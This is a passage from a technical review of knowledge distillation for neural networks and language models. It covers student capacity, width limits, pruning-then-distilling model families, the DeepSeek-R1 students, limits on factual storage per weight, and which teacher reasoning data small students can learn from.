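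The evidence is limited to average loss on web text. A network could reach the same average loss without learning some rare skill that a teacher would have taught it, and the proofs about parity functions show that a small network trained on labels can fail to learn a function it can represent. The "unlimited tokens" result is also an extrapolation from finite training data.

When data are scarce, a student trained on labels may never catch up with a distilled one. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that training on labels overtook distillation once the student had more data than its teacher, or was more expressive. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that with limited text but plenty of computation, a language model taught by another of the same kind can outperform one trained on labels with the best regularisation. Ba and Caruana's speech networks also had limited data. With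 far more transcribed speech, the label-trained networks might have caught up, but the experiment couldn't test this.

### Very patient teachers

An earlier result appears to contradict the finding that labels eventually win. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer and colleagues' 50-layer student needed about a tenth of its teacher's computation to run. The teacher scored 83.0% on ImageNet, and the student kept improving the longer it trained:

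| Passes through the training images | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 300 | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | 82.31% |

When Beyer and colleagues gave the same network the same long training with labels, it did much worse and eventually overfitted.

Long training worked only because the teacher labelled the images again each time they were altered. Beyer and colleagues cropped the photographs differently in every pass and blended pairs of them. When they instead recorded the teacher's output only once per photograph, the student began to overfit after about 600 passes.

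Busbridge and colleagues aren't sure why their conclusion differs, but they list several differences between the experiments. Beyer and colleagues repeated a small set of images thousands of times, while the language models saw mostly new text. The image task also had far fewer classes and usually one clear answer, and the networks had different designs.

The repetition seems the most likely cause. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so a network trained for 9,600 passes sees the same 1.3 million labels on every pass. A teacher can give a new and accurate target for every crop and blend, or over 12 billion different targets in total. The teacher had also trained on a much larger collection of photographs before ImageNet, so its outputs carried information that the ImageNet labels lacked. In the language experiments, new text came with new labels, so the teacher had no such advantage.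 If this is right, the two results are compatible, and a long-trained student does better than a network trained on labels mainly because ImageNet has no new labels to add. Beyer and colleagues didn't test this directly by training the 50-layer network on billions of different labelled photographs.

### Does width set a floor?

In the scaling law, a network of a given size has a loss that it can't get below, however much data it has. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that for students this floor comes from width. In their account, a network represents each feature of a text, such as being in French, as a direction in its hidden vectors. A layer can hold more features than it has units if only a few features are active at a time. If each feature is inactive a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, they estimate that a layer of width $d$ can hold

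$$d \times \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

features. A narrower student has to drop the least important ones, and the formula predicts its minimum loss from their combined importance.

Sarkar and Deka counted about 28,700 features in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers of width 1,024. Each feature was inactive 99.2% of the time. At that sparsity, a layer can hold about 27 features per unit, so a student of width 128 could hold only about 3,400 of them. Sarkar and Deka distilled the model into students of five different widths with the same number of layers, and measured each student's divergence from the teacher per token at temperature 2.

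| Student's width | Weights | Final divergence | Part attributed to missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 | 0.001 |

The last row is strong evidence against the idea that these numbers are floors set by width. The student had the same width and depth as its teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would have given a divergence of zero. Sarkar and Deka treat the remaining 0.586 as a fixed "architectural" part of every student's loss. A simpler explanation is that training hadn't reached a good solution, as happened with Stanton and colleagues' equal-size students.

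The students also had very little training. They trained for 30,000 steps, each on 32 passages of 512 tokens, which is about 0.5 billion tokens in total, or just over one token per weight for the widest student. When Sarkar and Deka trained the narrowest student for another 10,000 steps, its divergence fell by 2.8%, so even that student hadn't reached its lowest possible divergence.

The formula is also much less accurate than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a median prediction accuracy above 93% on small artificial networks, but in the body of the paper the corresponding figure of 93.9% is the mean absolute percentage error, so the predictions were off by an average of 94% of the true value. Their correlation with the measured losses was 0.93, so the formula is fairly good at ranking networks but poor at predicting how high their losses will be.

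Sarkar and Deka multiplied the predictions for the Pythia students by 8.97 and added a constant, and the adjusted predictions closely matched the five results. But fitting two numbers to five points is a weak test. They also fitted a different curve to the same results, and it levels off at 0.13 instead of 0.586. The formula also implies that a student needs a width of 1,065 to hold all the teacher's features, which is slightly more than the teacher's own width, so the formula can't give an exact limit.

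Wider students clearly did better with this amount of training. But the widest had more than twenty times as many weights as the narrowest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of overall size. Testing width itself would require much longer training and students with equal numbers of weights, some narrow and deep and others wide and shallow.

Making a student wider may also make it copy more of its teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a student's agreement with its teacher's correct answers from its agreement with the teacher's mistakes. Both increased with width, but agreement on mistakes grew much faster.

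## What small distilled language models keep and lose in use

Developers have released many small distilled language models, often trained on trillions of tokens. These models show what distillation can achieve at full scale, but they are poor evidence of why it works. Any two of them usually differ in data, training length and training method as well as size, and developers choose which test scores to publish.

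The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Google's small E2B model roughly matches the older Gemma 3 27B with a tenth as many weights. The two models are a generation apart, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) infers that Google distilled Gemma 4 because the training recipe resembles that of Gemma 3, which learned from a large teacher, but this isn't certain.

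Sanh and colleagues released DistilBERT, one of the first widely used students, in 2019. It had half the layers of its teacher, BERT, and kept about 97% of BERT's score on a set of language-understanding tests. Developers later tried to imitate proprietary models by training on their written answers. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that people often rated such imitators of ChatGPT about as highly as ChatGPT itself. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but they did hardly any better on tests of knowledge and problem solving than the models they started from.

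### Pruning a large model, then distilling it

Many small models now start as a pruned copy of a large one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that Meta made its Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights this way. Nvidia's 2024 Minitron method removes the parts of a model that matter least on sample text and trains the rest to match the original.

Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe a version of this method that produced a whole family of models. The company Mistral started from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion weights, and repeated two steps:

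1. Prune the model by removing layers, narrowing the vectors that pass between layers, and deleting the least active units inside each layer.
2. Train the pruned model on the 24-billion-weight parent's probabilities, without hard labels.

This gave a model with 14 billion weights. Mistral pruned that model to get a starting point for the 8-billion-weight one, then pruned the 8-billion-weight model to get a starting point for the 3-billion-weight one. The students trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the rival Qwen3 models, but the students' figure leaves out the tokens used to train the parent.

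*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar process that uses a half-size model as a second teacher, because distilling across a large size gap in one step often fails. Mistral also shrank the student gradually, but kept the same teacher throughout an eightfold reduction in size.

The table compares Mistral's parent and students before any training to follow instructions.

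| Test | 24B parent | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (written mathematics problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The smallest student did better than its parent on written mathematics and kept 88% of the parent's programming score, but it kept only 75% and 64% of the parent's scores on the two sets of factual questions. The results don't divide simply into skills kept and facts lost, because the smallest student scored less than half as much as the parent on MathVista, even though every student had the same image encoder as the parent.

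All three students beat the parent in the table on MATH, which copying that parent can't fully explain. The version of the teacher may be one reason. When Mistral trained a 3-billion-weight student on a teacher that had already learned to follow instructions, the student improved a lot at mathematics and programming but hardly at all on TriviaQA. The students' training data may also have contained more mathematics.

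Models of similar size from other developers show the same contrast. Gemma 3 4B scored 29.4 on MATH and 64.0 on TriviaQA, Qwen 3 4B scored 40.5 and 53.0, and the smallest Ministral scored 60.1 and 59.2. Training can apparently double a small model's mathematics score without teaching it unusually many facts.

Mistral also found a capacity gap. During this stage of training, a much stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3, produced worse students than the 24-billion-weight parent did. The stronger teacher produced better students in the later stage, when they learned to follow instructions.

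### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The students in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) learned from text instead of probabilities. DeepSeek used R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes long chains of reasoning, to produce 800,000 examples. The company then trained existing Qwen and Llama models to predict that text one token at a time. The table shows R1, its Qwen students and GPT-4o, a large model that doesn't write long reasoning before answering.

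| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
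| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, 36% on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench, so a developer could accurately report very different results by choosing the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the student scored only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. It beat GPT-4o at mathematics but lost to it at science and programming.

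DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without R1. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. After more than 10,000 steps, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The same starting model scored 72.6% and 57.2% when it was distilled from R1 instead.

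Both models had the same design and size, so a lack of capacity can't explain the lower scores, just as it couldn't for Ba and Caruana's shallow networks. The experiment tested only one reinforcement-learning recipe, so it doesn't prove that a 32-billion-weight model needs a teacher to reach 72.6%.

DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights failed. The models' answers grew longer and more repetitive but not more accurate. DeepSeek concluded that the method's success depends heavily on the model's capacity. But in another experiment, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. What a small model has already learned seems to matter as well as its size.

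*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model on only 920 of R1's answers made it outperform existing versions trained by reinforcement learning. The questions came from past AIME competitions, so they closely resembled some of the test questions. Still, 920 examples can't have taught the model much new mathematics. They probably taught it a way of working that made better use of what it already knew.

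*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. Given enough attempts, the original models could solve nearly every problem that they could solve after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-weight student distilled from R1 solved more problems than its original model, however many attempts both were given. The student had also trained on far more worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of a strong teacher from the value of its examples.

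A teacher also gives more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning, which usually gives one score for a whole answer. In on-policy distillation, the teacher assesses every token the student writes. Hugging Face reports that this took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning for small Qwen3 models and gave better results. It also notes that many teachers in 2026 are no larger than their students. Developers train several copies of a model to specialise in areas such as mathematics or programming, then combine their skills by distilling them all into one model of the same size.

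### Storage limits for facts

A short procedure can solve endless addition problems, so a model that has learned it doesn't need to store each answer. But the model has to store the year a particular bridge opened, or at least enough information to narrow it down, because no such procedure can produce it.

Counting gives a lower limit on the storage required. Suppose that a model has $W$ weights of $b$ bits each. It has at most $2^{bW}$ possible settings. If it has to store $K$ unrelated facts, each with $V$ possible values, there are $V^K$ possible sets of facts. Each set needs a different setting of the weights, so

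$$2^{bW} \ge V^K \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad W \ge \frac{K\log_2 V}{b}$$

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves this limit and constructs small networks whose size grows with the number of facts at about the rate the limit requires. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) credits the limit to earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. The limit applies to a model design that must be able to store any set of facts. Real facts have patterns, such as surnames that are common in one country, so a model can often store them in less space.

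The formula allows up to 16 bits of facts in a 16-bit weight, but in 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li measured only about 2 bits per weight in trained models. They trained the models on biographies of invented people and tested how well they learned attributes such as date of birth and employer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, puts the information about each person at about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The test gives partial credit when a model has learned only some of that information.

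At 2 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights can hold

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 2 \text{ billion bits} = 250 \text{ megabytes}$$

of facts, which is enough for about 42 million of these invented people. The weights themselves take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, or 450 megabytes for a billion weights. They trained models of different sizes on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models could memorise. The two estimates measure different things, because a model only has to reproduce a random sequence, but to learn a biography it must extract facts from sentences and connect them to the right person. Neither figure has replaced the other, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses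 a range of about 2 to 4 bits.

These limits don't show that any particular large model is full. A teacher with 24 billion weights could hold about 6 gigabytes of facts at 2 bits per weight, but it might have learned far less. In that case, a smaller student could in principle hold all the facts the teacher learned.

### Common and rare facts

Li tested whether newer models store more facts in the same number of weights. The test has 1,400 questions on facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists, divided into seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 points.

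Li then compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month in a smaller set of models.

Li concludes that factual knowledge doesn't compress, but the evidence is consistent with some compression. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, a new model could match a year-old model that has nearly twice as many weights. That is still far slower than the trend Li was testing, in which ability per weight doubles every three and a half months, or increases about elevenfold in a year.

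Li's choice of questions also favours large models, which must strengthen the relation between size and score. Li sorted the questions by which of six models, arranged mostly by size, could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Scores on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, showed almost no improvement over time either, but Li had them for only ten models.

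Small models lose rare facts first. On the easiest questions, a tenfold increase in size added only about 7 points. At the third level of obscurity, models with under a billion weights scored near zero, while the largest reached up to 97%. Even for the best-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47%. Every text about a famous bridge names it, but most don't mention when it opened.

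Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Li found that the total number of weights in these models predicted their factual scores better than the number used per token. A weight that does nothing on most text may therefore still store something useful. This could be a problem for pruning methods that judge weights on a small sample of text, because the sample won't contain most rare facts.

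### Which reasoning data small students can use

A teacher's best reasoning may be too unfamiliar for a small student to learn from. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, tested this with two large teachers' answers to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they chose the answer that the student was either most or least likely to have written itself. The table gives the average of the ten test scores they report for each student.

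| Student | One pass, familiar answers | One pass, unfamiliar answers | Five passes, familiar answers | Five passes, unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.8% | 13.3% | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| 3B | 29.7% | 18.7% | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 44.1% | 35.0% | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| 7B | 45.9% | 38.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| 8B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

After one pass through the data, every student did better when trained on familiar answers. After five passes, the two smallest students still did much better with familiar answers, but the two largest did slightly better with unfamiliar ones. In one example, the 1.5-billion-weight student trained on unfamiliar answers copied out the question and then repeated a wrong answer, while the 7-billion-weight student completed its reasoning.

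The disadvantage for the smallest students is large enough to be convincing. The advantage for the largest is less reliable, because it is only 1.0 and 1.5 points and Dang and colleagues reported, for each student on each test, the best of 20 scores recorded during training. The students also differed in more than size. For instance, the 7-billion-weight model had already been specialised for mathematics.

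Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple linear model. If $w_0$ is the student's starting weights and $w_*$ is the teacher's, the student ends at

$$\hat w = w_0 + P(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that the examples reveal and the student can represent. If the teacher's weights are (3, 4), and the student starts at (0, 0) and can change only the first number, it ends at (3, 0) however many examples it gets. This explains why a small student might gain nothing from some examples, but not why training on them would make it repeat itself.

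In 2025, Yuetai Li and colleagues found that small students often learned more from short chains of reasoning, or from weaker teachers, than from long chains written by strong ones. But small students can benefit a lot from distillation when the material suits them. Ramesh and colleagues found that distillation improved mathematics scores by 10.4% for a student with half a billion weights and by only 0.2% for one with 7 billion. The training examples in that study were at most 256 tokens long, much shorter than R1's reasoning. Students could also do up to 40% worse if their teacher hadn't trained on the task.

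Even a fairly small student can learn from carefully chosen examples of a much larger teacher's long reasoning. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on a teacher's written answers. It outperformed several models of around 32 billion weights on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. Dang and colleagues identify the teacher as a model with about 120 billion weights.

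### Written reasoning in place of layers

The proofs about depth suggest that a shallow language model can get the extra steps it needs by writing out its reasoning. A 26-layer model that writes 8,000 tokens runs 208,000 layers in sequence. R1's smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024, which shows that written reasoning can make up for a large difference in size on some problems.

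Size still matters when models write out their reasoning steps. In *Ministral 3*, the reasoning versions of the three students, with 40, 34 and 26 layers, scored 85.0%, 78.7% and 72.1% on the 2025 AIME, and 71.2%, 66.8% and 53.4% on GPQA Diamond. The models with fewer layers were also narrower, so these results can't show how many written steps would replace one layer.

Small models can also have trouble using the extra steps. When Mistral trained its 3-billion-weight model on written reasoning in the ordinary way, the model repeated itself and sometimes never finished its answer. Training it on the probabilities of a larger reasoning model reduced the problem.

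Writing out reasoning helps models less with recalling facts. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 points. R1 scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, while the model it started from, with the same number of weights, scored 20.1%. Reasoning can therefore help a model recall facts that it has stored but can't retrieve directly. The benefit disappeared on Li's most obscure questions, presumably because the models had never stored the answers.
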